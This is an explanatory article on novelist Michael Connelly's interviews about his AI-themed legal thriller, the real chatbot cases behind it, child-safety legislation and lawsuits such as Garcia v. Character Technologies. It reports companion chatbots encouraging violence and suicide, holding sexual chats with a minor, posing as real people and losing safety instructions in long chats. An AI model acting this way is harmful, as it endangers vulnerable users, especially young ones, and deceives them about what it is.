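# Michael Connelly on AI dangers, guardrails and accountability in the interviews for The Proving Ground

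## The novel and the interviews

Michael Connelly is an American crime novelist, born in Philadelphia in 1956, who reported on crime for newspapers in Florida and Los Angeles before he turned to fiction. According to New Statesman's *Michael Connelly Q&A* (2026), he has written 41 novels and one work of non-fiction, with sales of 89 million copies. The best-known novels follow Harry Bosch, a Los Angeles police detective, and Mickey Haller, a lawyer who first worked from the back seat of a Lincoln. On 21 October 2025 Connelly published *The Proving Ground*, a legal thriller about an artificial intelligence (AI) company whose chatbot told a boy he could kill a girl. In interviews about the book, he said that AI would change the world for the better, but that it was moving fast with too little oversight.

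### The lawsuit in the book

*The Proving Ground* is the eighth Haller novel and the first in which criminal defence is not Haller's main business. He now brings civil suits and calls himself a public interest lawyer. Connelly gave two reasons for the change in an interview with L. Wayne Hicks for CrimeReads. Haller had ended the previous novel, *Resurrection Walk*, disillusioned and wanting a new direction, and after seven books about criminal defence, Connelly said, the formula "was going to get old for me". He therefore moved Haller to civil court partly to keep a long series fresh, as well as to write about AI.

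Haller represents Brenda Randolph, whose 16-year-old daughter, Rebecca, was killed by Aaron Colton, a boy she had just broken up with. Aaron had grown attached to Clair, a companion chatbot, which is a conversational AI product designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Publishers Weekly's *The Proving Ground* (2025) describes Clair as misogynistic and says the attachment had already caused a rift between the two teenagers. Clair's maker, Tidalwaiv Technologies, aimed the product at teenagers but never trained it for them, and overrode objections from its staff. (In training, an AI model learns from large amounts of text, which may include copyrighted books.) Tidalwaiv's founder, Victor Wendt, wants to settle before a verdict can ruin a merger. In a review reprinted in The Poisoned Pen's *Michael Connelly's New Lincoln Lawyer Novel* (2025), the critic Oline Cogdill notes that Randolph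 has told Haller to hold out for a public apology and an assurance of safeguards, whatever sum the company offers.

Both reviewers call the case a negligence suit, which means that Randolph accuses Tidalwaiv of failing to take reasonable care and so harming someone to whom it owed care. In the opening chapters on Michael Connelly's website, Haller tells the judge that "in essence, this is a product-liability case". Product liability is a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm from a defective or inadequately labelled product. When the story opens, the parties are in discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. Tidalwaiv has handed over twelve terabytes, with the important passages blacked out. Haller cannot follow much of the science in the rest, so he accepts help from Jack McEvoy, a journalist who turns up outside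 the courtroom and offers to work for free in return for a book. According to the novel's page on Connelly's website, McEvoy's digging eventually leads to the key witness, a frightened whistleblower.

Haller tells the story himself, as an advocate. He introduces the lawsuit as "a fight for the future of everyone", then concedes that this is at least how he would argue it. Connelly has kept some distance from his narrator's language. "It's Mickey who calls AI the Wild West in the book," he told Maguire (2025) in *Michael Connelly Takes on AI*, an interview for the Sydney Morning Herald. But he has made the same complaint in plainer words, calling AI "pretty much an unregulated world at the moment" in The Strand Magazine's *Interview with Michael Connelly*.

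### Jack McEvoy and the earlier technologies

Connelly writes about McEvoy when a new technology interests him. In The Irish Times' *Michael Connelly* (2025), he said the first McEvoy book, almost thirty years ago, was about "this new thing called the internet", the second was about data storage, and the third was about the collection and analysis of DNA. The novels are *The Poet* (1996), *The Scarecrow* (2009) and *Fair Warning* (2020). In *The Proving Ground*, these are the titles of three non-fiction bestsellers by McEvoy, who now writes an online newsletter about what he calls the follies of technology. He tells Haller that he writes about technology "and how it can be turned against us".

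Connelly describes his own interest in nearly the same terms. In an interview with the New Zealand broadcaster Jack Tame, reported in Newstalk ZB's *Michael Connelly 'raises a flag' on AI in newest Mickey Haller novel* (2025), he said that with every great discovery "there's always somebody out there who is looking to turn it against" us. He added that AI was "primed" for him. Connelly told Hicks that McEvoy is probably the most like him of all his characters, and that when he writes McEvoy he simply puts down what he himself would say, do and think.

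That makes McEvoy a better guide to Connelly's views than Haller is, but still not a reliable one. McEvoy is a supporting character (Connelly told The Irish Times that he kept "a collar on him"), and he has his own motives for what he says. When he says that the Randolph case brings together the good and bad of a world-changing technology, he is trying to get access to the case.

The idea that somebody turns each invention against people also fits the earlier books better than this one. In *Fair Warning*, as AARP (2020) summarised the plot, McEvoy uncovers a string of killings whose victims had all sent their DNA to a genetic testing site. A criminal is exploiting data that an industry has failed to protect. Clair is dangerous as Tidalwaiv released it, without anyone hijacking it, and the people who built and released it are at fault. McEvoy's phrase for his villains, "criminals and other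 unscrupulous people", is broad enough to cover a careless company, but carelessness is a different wrong from murder, and civil courts usually deal with it.

Connelly's account of how the two characters came to share a book is more practical. He had been collecting material on a man who broke into Windsor Castle after a chatbot encouraged him to kill the Queen. Connelly then read a Florida lawsuit over a boy's suicide, which he told Hicks gave him a blueprint for a trial. A trial called for Haller, and Connelly then had to find a way to bring in McEvoy, his regular character for stories about technology.

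Connelly also habitually writes current events into his fiction, and AI was one of them. He told Maguire that he rewrote a large part of the same novel to include the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, in which he lost a house, and that his next one would include immigration raids.

### The interviews

Connelly made most of his comments about AI during a publicity campaign of about two months, giving similar answers to different interviewers. The campaign began in earnest two days before publication, when three outlets in three countries ran interviews with him. The Guardian's *'Every Kind of Creative Discipline Is in Danger'* (2025) led with his fear that AI was moving so fast that the novel would seem "archaic" before it came out. His editor, Asya Muchnick, told Publishers Weekly that within weeks of his handing in the manuscript, news stories were already mirroring its plot.

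Some of the conversations are recordings with only a short notice in print. RNZ's *Michael Connelly* (2025), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, describes the programme as a discussion of "the explosion of AI" and the lack of regulation around it. WAMC's *Michael Connelly*, from an American public radio station, describes the novel as being about what happens when AI crosses "dangerous ethical lines". Neither notice quotes Connelly, so the wording is the broadcasters'. Connelly also spoke with Muchnick at an online event, which *Join The Proving Ground Book Club* advertised on his website and which survives as a video full of spoilers.

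Connelly also went on tour. The Poisoned Pen, a bookshop, announced a 23 October talk in Scottsdale, Arizona, and St. Pete Catalyst listed a 28 October evening with the novelist Lori Roy in St. Petersburg, Florida. *Michael Connelly discussing THE PROVING GROUND w/Matt Coyle*, a notice from Warwick's, advertised an appearance at the University of San Diego. All three notices were written before the events, so they are not evidence of what he told the audiences.

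Connelly gave two longer interviews after the campaign. In *Michael Connelly*, an episode of the writing podcast How I Write, he explained how he had built the book. In Prospect's *Michael Connelly* (2026), published while he was promoting his next novel, *Ironwood*, he discussed what AI might do to publishing.

| Date | Outlet | Form | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | The Guardian | Newspaper interview | Speed of AI development; danger to creative work |
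| 19 October 2025 | The Irish Times | Newspaper interview | Benefits of AI; lack of foresight and control; McEvoy; copyright |
| 19 October 2025 | RNZ, *Sunday Morning* | Radio; programme notes only | AI, regulation and the sources of his plots |
| Around publication | Hicks, CrimeReads | Questions and answers | Haller's move to civil law; the real cases; McEvoy; television |
| Autumn 2025 | The Strand Magazine | Questions and answers | The real cases; medicine; lack of regulation; literary influences |
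| 8 November 2025 | Newstalk ZB | Radio, with printed quotations | Misuse of inventions; whether AI is moving too fast |
| 18 November 2025 | Michael Connelly's website | Online book club; recording | The novel, with his editor |
| 2 December 2025 | WAMC, *The Book Show* | Radio; programme notes only | The novel and the ethics of AI |
| 19 December 2025 | Maguire, Sydney Morning Herald | Newspaper interview | The real cases; copyright; what his books are for |
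| Early 2026 | How I Write | Podcast with transcript | Putting AI on trial in fiction |
| 7 April 2026 | Prospect | Magazine interview | AI and the future of publishing |

### Good on the whole

Connelly tends to mention the benefits of AI before its dangers. "AI is good, and it will change the world for the better," he told The Irish Times, before saying that a lack of foresight, government control and common sense scares him. He said much the same to Newstalk ZB three weeks later and then asked, "are we moving too fast?" He comes closest to giving examples in The Strand Magazine, where he says that AI is "engulfing us on all levels" and that most of what it brings is "fantastic advances, like in medicine and communications".

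He does not go much further than that, and he names no drug, diagnosis or tool. He told the same magazine that he had never knowingly used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, because he is suing the company as one of the named authors in a class action. His optimism looks more like a concession he makes before stating his worry than a conclusion he has worked out. Still, it shows that he objects to the way people are building and releasing AI, and does not think AI itself is a mistake that somebody should stop.

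His tone was darker in the spring. He told Prospect that if AI can tailor books about characters that readers love, "there's going to be no publishing industry". The headline omits that condition and has him predict that AI will destroy literature. The AI-written fiction he had read felt "soulless" to him, though he expected it to improve. His forecast was only about his own trade, and he could still expect great things from AI in medicine.

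Connelly avoids claiming that the novel has a message. "I don't wanna say it's didactic," he told Newstalk ZB, though he said it might "raise a flag" and prompt people to take a look. He told Maguire that his books are entertainment and that he does not want to tell anybody how to think, but that he likes "to plant questions". He explained his aim most fully to How I Write, saying he wanted a story that would "essentially put AI on trial". A courtroom suited him because each witness can be answered by another, so the reader hears every point of view. He also said there that AI has the power to improve things brilliantly and "to bring things down".

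Connelly's claim that the book prescribes no policy is fair, but the questions he raises in it are not neutral. He gave The Irish Times the example "Should there be more guardrails, or better guardrails", and a reader who chooses either option has agreed that the present ones are inadequate. The trial also favors the plaintiff. Witnesses may speak for both sides, but the plaintiff's lawyer narrates, and the company he is suing did ignore warnings from its own staff.

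Connelly uses the word "guardrails" in two senses. The usual technical sense is limits meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output, which is what Haller means when he demands to know how Clair "jumped those guardrails". Connelly also uses the word for laws and rules that bind AI companies. When he told The Irish Times that the authors suing OpenAI hoped "to establish guardrails", he was talking about copyright rules. A company can install technical guardrails by itself, and may do so badly, but binding rules need a legislature, a regulator or a court.

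## Chatbots, young users and missing safeguards

Connelly generalises from two real cases when he says that guardrails are missing, in either sense of the word. One ended in a criminal court, where a judge made findings on the evidence. The other was a lawsuit by a boy's mother, and most of what the public knows about it comes from her allegations. Connelly tells both stories with equal confidence and gets some details wrong.

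### The man at Windsor Castle

Connelly told The Strand Magazine about "a kid" who, encouraged by a chatbot, climbed over the wall of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to shoot the Queen and was "tackled right away". The intruder, Jaswant Singh Chail, did carry a crossbow, but he was 19 when he broke in on Christmas Day 2021, and nobody tackled him. The BBC (2023) reported that he had been in the grounds for about two hours before an officer spotted him, and that he surrendered as soon as the officer told him to drop the weapon.

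Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, reconstructed the months before the break-in after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence. Chail formed his plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app on which users create artificial companions, until 2 December. He named his companion Sarai and told it that he was an assassin. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, the chatbot replied that it did not think so, and when he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. On Christmas Eve it agreed that the two of them would be united in death.

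But when Chail wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, Sarai answered that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered those words while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of them, and Hilliard accepted this. Hilliard also found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the break-in but had thought of killing the Queen before he fell ill. One psychiatrist considered him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. The prosecution's expert thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions.

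Connelly's word "encouraged" is accurate, but his suggestion that the chatbot explains Chail's motive is mistaken, since Chail had both the motive and the crossbow before he began using the chatbot. Chail pleaded guilty to three offences and received a nine-year sentence, which he was to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

### The boy in Orlando

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in Orlando, Florida, on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, traced his decline to April 2023, when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. His favourites were characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Within weeks he was withdrawn and had left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not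 know about the app saw him five times that winter, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and recommended less social media.

Garcia alleges that the chatbot kept bringing up suicide after Setzer mentioned it, and that it once told him his doubts about a plan were no reason to stop. In their last exchange, Setzer wrote about coming home to Daenerys, the chatbot's character, and the character asked him to.

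Connelly gets the boy's age and city right, but his claim that the chatbot encouraged the boy to kill himself "so they could be together in eternity" goes further than the messages. Garcia reads "come home" as an invitation to die, and a jury might have agreed with her, but the chatbot did not say that explicitly. Connelly's phrase is closer to what Chail and Sarai said to each other, and he may have confused the two cases.

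Connelly also leaves out that these are allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) took Garcia's account as true only to decide whether the case could go ahead. The messages are strong evidence of what the chatbot produced, but the order did not decide whether they caused the death. Early news coverage was more careful than he was. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* attributed the claim to the lawsuit in the second half of its headline.

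### From two cases to an argument

Pieced together from the interviews, Connelly's argument is that a lonely young person grows attached to a chatbot, which then encourages something terrible, and that a company has put this chatbot on the market for profit without any authority checking it first. The argument concerns harm that people suffer now from products that companies control and could withdraw. It does not depend on the separate fear that advanced AI might escape human control, which Connelly does not discuss in the interviews.

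In the novel a minor kills someone else. Neither of the real cases Connelly cites fully matches this, since Chail was an adult and Setzer harmed only himself. The nearest real parallel is a case he does not mention. Branch, in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, describes a Texas lawsuit alleging that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a child to kill his parents after they limited his screen time. Connelly did tell The Irish Times that similar lawsuits, over both suicide and violence, were "becoming a groundswell". By June 2026 at least six families were suing Character.AI, according to *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026). One of them had lost a 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, who had told a chatbot about suicidal feelings 55 times without it directing her to crisis support.

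Many people could become attached to chatbots. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told a Senate subcommittee that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and that over half used them regularly. Torney works for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. He counts general chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions when people use them for emotional support, so his figure may cover much more than apps like Character.AI. In the same research, Mackie reports, a third of teenagers found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, and a third said a companion had made them uncomfortable. Most of this use is presumably harmless.

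The evidence on dangerous replies comes mainly from lawsuits and from tests. Torney's organisation opened accounts posing as teenagers and raised self-harm or suicide with the chatbot made by Meta, which owns Instagram. Only about one conversation in five produced an appropriate crisis response. That is a serious failure in a product that millions of teenagers can open from their message inbox. But such a test measures how a chatbot responds to a child in danger, not how many children come to harm. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls the effects of companions under-researched.

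The profit motive also needs qualifying. Garcia's complaint puts Character.AI's running costs at $30 million a month and its paying subscribers at about 139,000, who at $9.99 each would bring in less than $1.4 million. On those figures the company was losing money heavily, but it still had an incentive to attract users. Garcia argues that the founders wanted young users' data and a rich buyer, and in August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and hire the founders.

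### What "coded" gets right and wrong

Connelly describes the problem with chatbots as men of thirty having "coded" them for children of thirteen. He put it more loosely to The Strand Magazine, describing a 14-year-old under the sway of "basically a robot that's been programmed by much older people". This description makes a company's responsibility vivid, but it misleads about how a chatbot comes to write what it writes.

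A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, which generates replies from patterns in its training text rather than using replies programmers wrote in advance. Torney says the training text includes suicide forums and extremist manifestos, and that traces of this material can surface in conversations with teenagers when filters fail.

On Character.AI, a user can create a new character on top of the underlying model by supplying a name, a short description, a greeting and a "definition", which is usually sample dialogue. According to Garcia's complaint, the model generates everything the character says except the greeting. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegation that the characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training, though the user's inputs influence them. Garcia adds that users' instructions may have no effect, so a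 character told not to behave sexually may do so anyway.

The company also decides how human the product should seem. Character.AI displayed the three dots that normally show a person typing, and its characters would stammer, say "Uhm" and often insist that they were real people. A teenager who talks to the same character for hours may also become less protected as the chat goes on. According to Torney, a model can hold only so much text in its working memory, so a long chat may push out the safety instructions it started with.

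Age limits affect who sees a chatbot's replies, and can affect the replies themselves if a company runs a stricter version for minors. Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's app store until about July 2024, when the rating changed to 17+. Garcia alleges that nothing in the app kept her son out or slowed him down, and that the chatbot continued its sexual conversations with him after he mentioned his age.

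Adults chose the typing dots, the 12+ rating and the launch date, and Connelly is right to look for the people behind the robot. But nobody at the company wrote the messages to Setzer, although "coded" implies that someone did, and the programmers' age explains little. A team of fifteen-year-olds who trained the same model on the same text would have got much the same replies. It matters more whether anyone tests the product on the kinds of conversations teenagers have. The novel is better on this point than the interviews, because its fictional company, Tidalwaiv, is at fault for aiming Clair at teenagers without having trained it for them.

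### Speed and oversight in 2025

Connelly complains about the speed of AI partly as a novelist who feared his book would seem "archaic" on publication. He also complains that companies release products before anybody has worked out the rules, and Character.AI's history supports him. The app launched in September 2022. Its rating changed nearly two years later, after Setzer's death, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, more than three years after the launch.

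Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, quoted Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, as saying he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". According to her lawsuit, Shazeer and his co-founder had earlier worked at Google, which refused to release their chatbot because of safety and fairness concerns. If that is right, Google showed the common sense that Connelly finds lacking, and the founders left and launched a chatbot anyway.

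Connelly's complaint that there was "no government oversight" is too strong if taken literally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could already act against deceptive advertising, and in September 2025 it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. A federal law protected the privacy of children under 13. California's new law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, refer users to crisis services and report on those referrals every year. Operators must also remind minors every three hours to take a break.

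However, none of this required a check before release. An inquiry gathers information, the privacy law did not protect a 14-year-old, and SB 243 was only days old when the novel came out. In autumn 2025, Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, used Haller's comparison, noting that people often describe federal AI regulation as the Wild West. Branch described the rules in detail as a "fragmented and incomplete patchwork". Connelly's milder phrase, "pretty much an unregulated world", fairly described the requirements a company then had to meet before offering a companion chatbot to American teenagers.

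### What has changed since

Connelly's complaint about the lack of oversight is now somewhat dated. By August 2026, ITIF had counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and listed eight states whose approaches to conversations about suicide resembled California's. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes the states as filling a gap left by Congress. Companies have also introduced their own limits.

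| Measure | Main effect on young users | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Crisis procedures, annual reports and break reminders | Passed in October 2025 |
| AB 1064, California | Ban on companion chatbots for under-18s | Vetoed by the governor |
| GUARD Act, federal | Age verification and a ban for minors | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act, federal | Family accounts and parental controls | Introduced in the Senate in April 2026 |
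| KIDS Act, federal | Package of online safety rules, some for chatbots | Passed by the House in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's age prediction | Filtered version of ChatGPT for users it judges to be under 18 | Announced in early 2026 |
| Meta's limits on AI characters | No access for teenagers unless a parent approves | Company policy by August 2026 |

Congress agrees that it should act to protect children online but has had trouble agreeing on how. The House passed its children's online safety package overwhelmingly, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences, as Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The committee advanced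 four proposals in all, some of them aimed at chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported in September that technology companies were also trying to write state safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products. Connelly's distrust of the industry is not obviously misplaced, although his picture of it as unsupervised is out of date.

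### The case against bans and age checks

Branch wants Congress to keep minors away from emotionally immersive companions, as it does with tobacco and gambling. The GUARD Act comes close to that, and Common Sense Media has endorsed it. Mackie describes it as a ban on minors using AI chatbots, with narrow exceptions for educational tools that cover a single subject. Critics think the ban is far too broad. Andy Jun of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told Mackie that the bill would cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and violate minors' right to receive information under the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US constitution. Mackie also notes that the bill has no rules for what a company's chatbot must do when a child talks about suicide.

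Age checks also affect adults, because a company cannot find the children among its users without checking everyone. ITIF objects that identity checks force people to give up their anonymity and that some adults have no identity document. Estimating age is less intrusive. OpenAI uses signals such as the age of an account and the hours when it is active, and a user wrongly placed in the under-18 version can correct the mistake with a selfie. ITIF would prefer that parents mark a device once as a child's and that apps offering age-restricted material be required to check for the mark.

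Parental controls also have opponents. The CHATBOT Act would set up family accounts for children under 13, and ITIF says it would also collect logs of children's conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). ITIF likes the bill's emphasis on parents but worries about the logs, because some children have good reason to keep their questions about their health or sexuality private from their parents.

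A ban would also remove whatever good the chatbots do. Mackie cites an analysis of 51 studies that found large improvements in learning when schools used AI in a structured way, and ITIF notes that much of rural America is short of mental health professionals. These benefits are a good argument against banning teenagers from every chatbot, but a much weaker defense of a product that poses as a lover or a licensed therapist. A law could treat such products differently from other chatbots. ITIF praises a revised Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, for sorting chatbots into tiers.

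### What Connelly asks for

Connelly wants more or better guardrails, more government control and more common sense. He does not say who should check a chatbot, what tests it would have to pass, or whether the check should come before release. Garcia was more specific when she testified a month before the novel appeared. She asked Congress to require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols, prohibit "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give parents access to their children's data, and preserve the state laws that let families sue.

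The cases that worry Connelly call for different safeguards, and "more guardrails" doesn't specify which. An effective age limit of 17 would have kept Setzer off Character.AI, and a crisis procedure might have interrupted the conversations about suicide. Neither a ban for minors nor an age check would have affected Chail, who was 19. A ban would have covered the fictional Aaron Colton, who is 16, but a procedure written for suicide and self-harm, like California's, might have missed a conversation about killing somebody else.

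## The courtroom as a way to hold companies to account

Connelly found the plot for his trial in a real lawsuit. He told Hicks that he got hold of the filing in the Florida case, which he remembered as 150 pages long, and noticed "novel motions" that he could turn into drama. The complaint also quotes Setzer's chats at length, so he could see from it how such conversations go. He told How I Write that a trial also lets each side answer the other. These are good reasons to set a story in court, but they do not commit him to the view that courts can control AI companies. He came closer to that view on copyright, when he told The Irish Times he hoped that a settlement with authors would teach such companies a lesson.

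The novel and its admirers make the stronger claim. Haller wants to argue that everyone's future depends on the case. McEvoy notes that people sue over AI every week but that this is "the case that is going to trial". A Crime Monthly review quoted on Connelly's website praises a drama about "technology, accountability, and the human cost of progress". Real families have since tried much of what Brenda Randolph tries, with mixed results.

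### The hearing that opens the novel

The story begins at a pretrial hearing in a federal court in Los Angeles. Haller claims that Clair told Aaron to take his father's gun to school and said it was okay to shoot people. He needs to show how that could happen, and Tidalwaiv holds the evidence. Its lawyers, the twins Marcus and Mitchell Mason, say the blacked-out passages are trade secrets, "the keys to the kingdom" in a competitive industry. Haller answers that the company cannot rely on its guardrails and also refuse to reveal them.

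The judge, Margaret Ruhlin, leans towards Haller. The Masons then propose a special master, an outsider appointed by the court, to decide what he may see. This seemingly fair proposal would delay the case, which suits a company that hopes to be sold before a verdict. Haller works on contingency, so he earns nothing unless he wins.

The two sides also fight over Rikki Patel, a former employee who objected to Clair from the start. Patel signed a nondisclosure agreement when he left, and the Masons want him off the witness list. Haller argues that Patel signed out of fear and that California courts routinely refuse to enforce such agreements. Ruhlin reminds him that this is a federal court and postpones both rulings until the following Monday.

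Mitchell Mason complains that Randolph has rejected a generous settlement so that Haller can keep grandstanding. Ruhlin cuts him off with "Every plaintiff has the right to a trial." She overstates the right, because a real plaintiff can lose before trial if the law does not recognise the claim or the evidence is too thin. Winning the argument over the documents would not make them public either, because judges commonly let a company hand over its secrets on condition that only the other side's lawyers and experts read them. Doe (2025), a mother who was suing Character.AI, told senators that the company was "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view".

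### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff generally must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real loss. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to show carelessness, only that a defect in the product caused the harm.

Duty was the easier part of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway found no authority for Megan Garcia's argument that control over the app amounted to control over her son. But Conway accepted the broader argument that, under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. Florida also extends strict liability to bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures. Both rules would help someone in Randolph's position,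 because her daughter was never Tidalwaiv's customer, but Randolph is suing in California.

Causation is harder to prove, especially when the user kills someone else. Aaron had his own motive and chose to kill. Haller must persuade a jury that Rebecca would have lived if Clair had been properly made. He must also show that Aaron's crime did not break the legal link between the company and her death. A deliberate crime by a third person often breaks that link unless the defendant could have foreseen the crime. The Masons could blame the breakup, the father whose gun Aaron took, or Aaron himself.

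Earlier plaintiffs did badly with similar claims. Conway cites a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and another case in which plaintiffs blamed games, films and internet material for killings by someone who had consumed them. In both, the courts held that the ideas in such works are not products. Chatbot plaintiffs have a better argument because a chatbot responds to one person, while a film is the same for every viewer. The chatbot also usually leaves a record of what it wrote. A jury can compare that record with what the user did next, although it cannot prove that the words led the user to act.

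### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the lawsuit. She heard arguments in April 2025 and in May let nearly all of the case go ahead.

| Claim | Main issue | Result in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Whether the app is a product | Went ahead, for design defects only |
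| Negligence | Whether the company owed a duty of care | Went ahead |
| Failure to warn | Whether a warning would have changed what Garcia did | Went ahead |
| Negligence per se (breach of a safety law) | Whether the chats broke a Florida law on simulated sexual activity online with under-16s | Went ahead |
| Deceptive trade practices | Whether characters that posed as real people misled Setzer | Went ahead |
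| Unjust enrichment | Whether the defendants unfairly kept the benefit of his fees and data | Went ahead |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Whether there was outrageous conduct aimed at Garcia herself | Dismissed |

The defendants said that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Garcia had complained about what the characters said, including their remarks on sex and suicide. She had also complained about the app's design, saying that it had no age check or way to report problems and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. Conway treated the app as a product only for the design complaints, relying partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's distracting app.

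A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its content because the product's function is to produce words. A character's "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of the conversation. Haller's slogan that his case is "about guardrails" would work well under this ruling because he is attacking the absence of limits rather than an opinion Clair expressed.

Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing power that Character.AI could not have existed without, and that Google's employees had studied the dangers. Conway thought these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google liable as a component maker and for aiding the startup's wrongdoing. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had power over the two founders.

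The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, called the decision "truly historic". The decision was important, but it only allowed her to continue the case. The lawsuit, which inspired the trial in Connelly's novel, had not reached trial when the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Dawn reported that the agreements also covered lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the terms were secret. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

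### Free speech as a "mechanical right"

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes "a mountain" of cases supporting this argument. According to Courthouse News, the company cited lawsuits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons and Dragons.

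Connelly says the judge refused to give a machine human rights. Conway did write in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights therefore does not protect it, citing a 1983 appeal involving Blackie, a talking cat. But the company's case relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote, rather than on any right of the chatbot's own. Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for them, and compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers.

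Conway left open whether the chatbot's output was speech at all. The defendants compared it to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, but she thought they had not explained why the similarity mattered. Speech has to express something, and Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to a language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Goldman draws attention to that qualifier in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Courthouse News left it out and reported that she had said language models are not speech. Connelly also made the ruling sound more final than it was. The company could have raised the defence again later in the case.

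Connelly's question about whether free speech can be a "mechanical right" is better than his summary. The literal answer is no, because a machine has no constitutional rights. The harder question is whether the law should protect words that no person chose. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* sets out both sides. Garcia argued that Character Technologies had to show an intention behind the expression, and that language models have none in the human sense. The company replied that the chats were "pure speech", which requires no proof of intent.

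The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed a brief in the case, thinks the image of a talking robot is misleading. It argues that the people who build a chatbot and the people who use it all make expressive choices, and that users also have a right to receive information. If the output had no protection, a government might ban chatbots that criticise it. That is a good reason not to declare all chatbot output unprotected, but it does not make a company immune whatever its chatbot writes, just as the First Amendment does not protect a person who threatens or defames someone.

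An appeals court might have given a clearer answer. FIRE, a free speech group, called Conway's analysis "cursory", and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement then removed the usual opportunity to appeal, which comes after a final judgment.

### Lawsuits over violence against others

The real case closest to Randolph's in legal form is *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tort case tracker*. The estate of Suzanne Eberson Adams is suing over ChatGPT's alleged role in her murder by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. As in the novel, the victim's side blames a company for a user's crime. But Soelberg was 56, so the case does not involve Connelly's worry about children.

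A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to seven more lawsuits in April 2026. Edelson (2026), the law firm that brought them, says OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance. If the families can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to call the crime unforeseeable. OpenAI's fault would then lie partly in ignoring a warning, whereas Haller alleges that Clair encouraged the killer. Edelson's summary is one side's account, and the firm is also advertising for clients.

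Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit in which ChatGPT allegedly fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT went further than Clair by giving practical help as well as approval. The user in the Texas case, a child whom a chatbot allegedly urged to kill his parents, is closer in age to the user in the novel. The January settlement probably included the Texas case.

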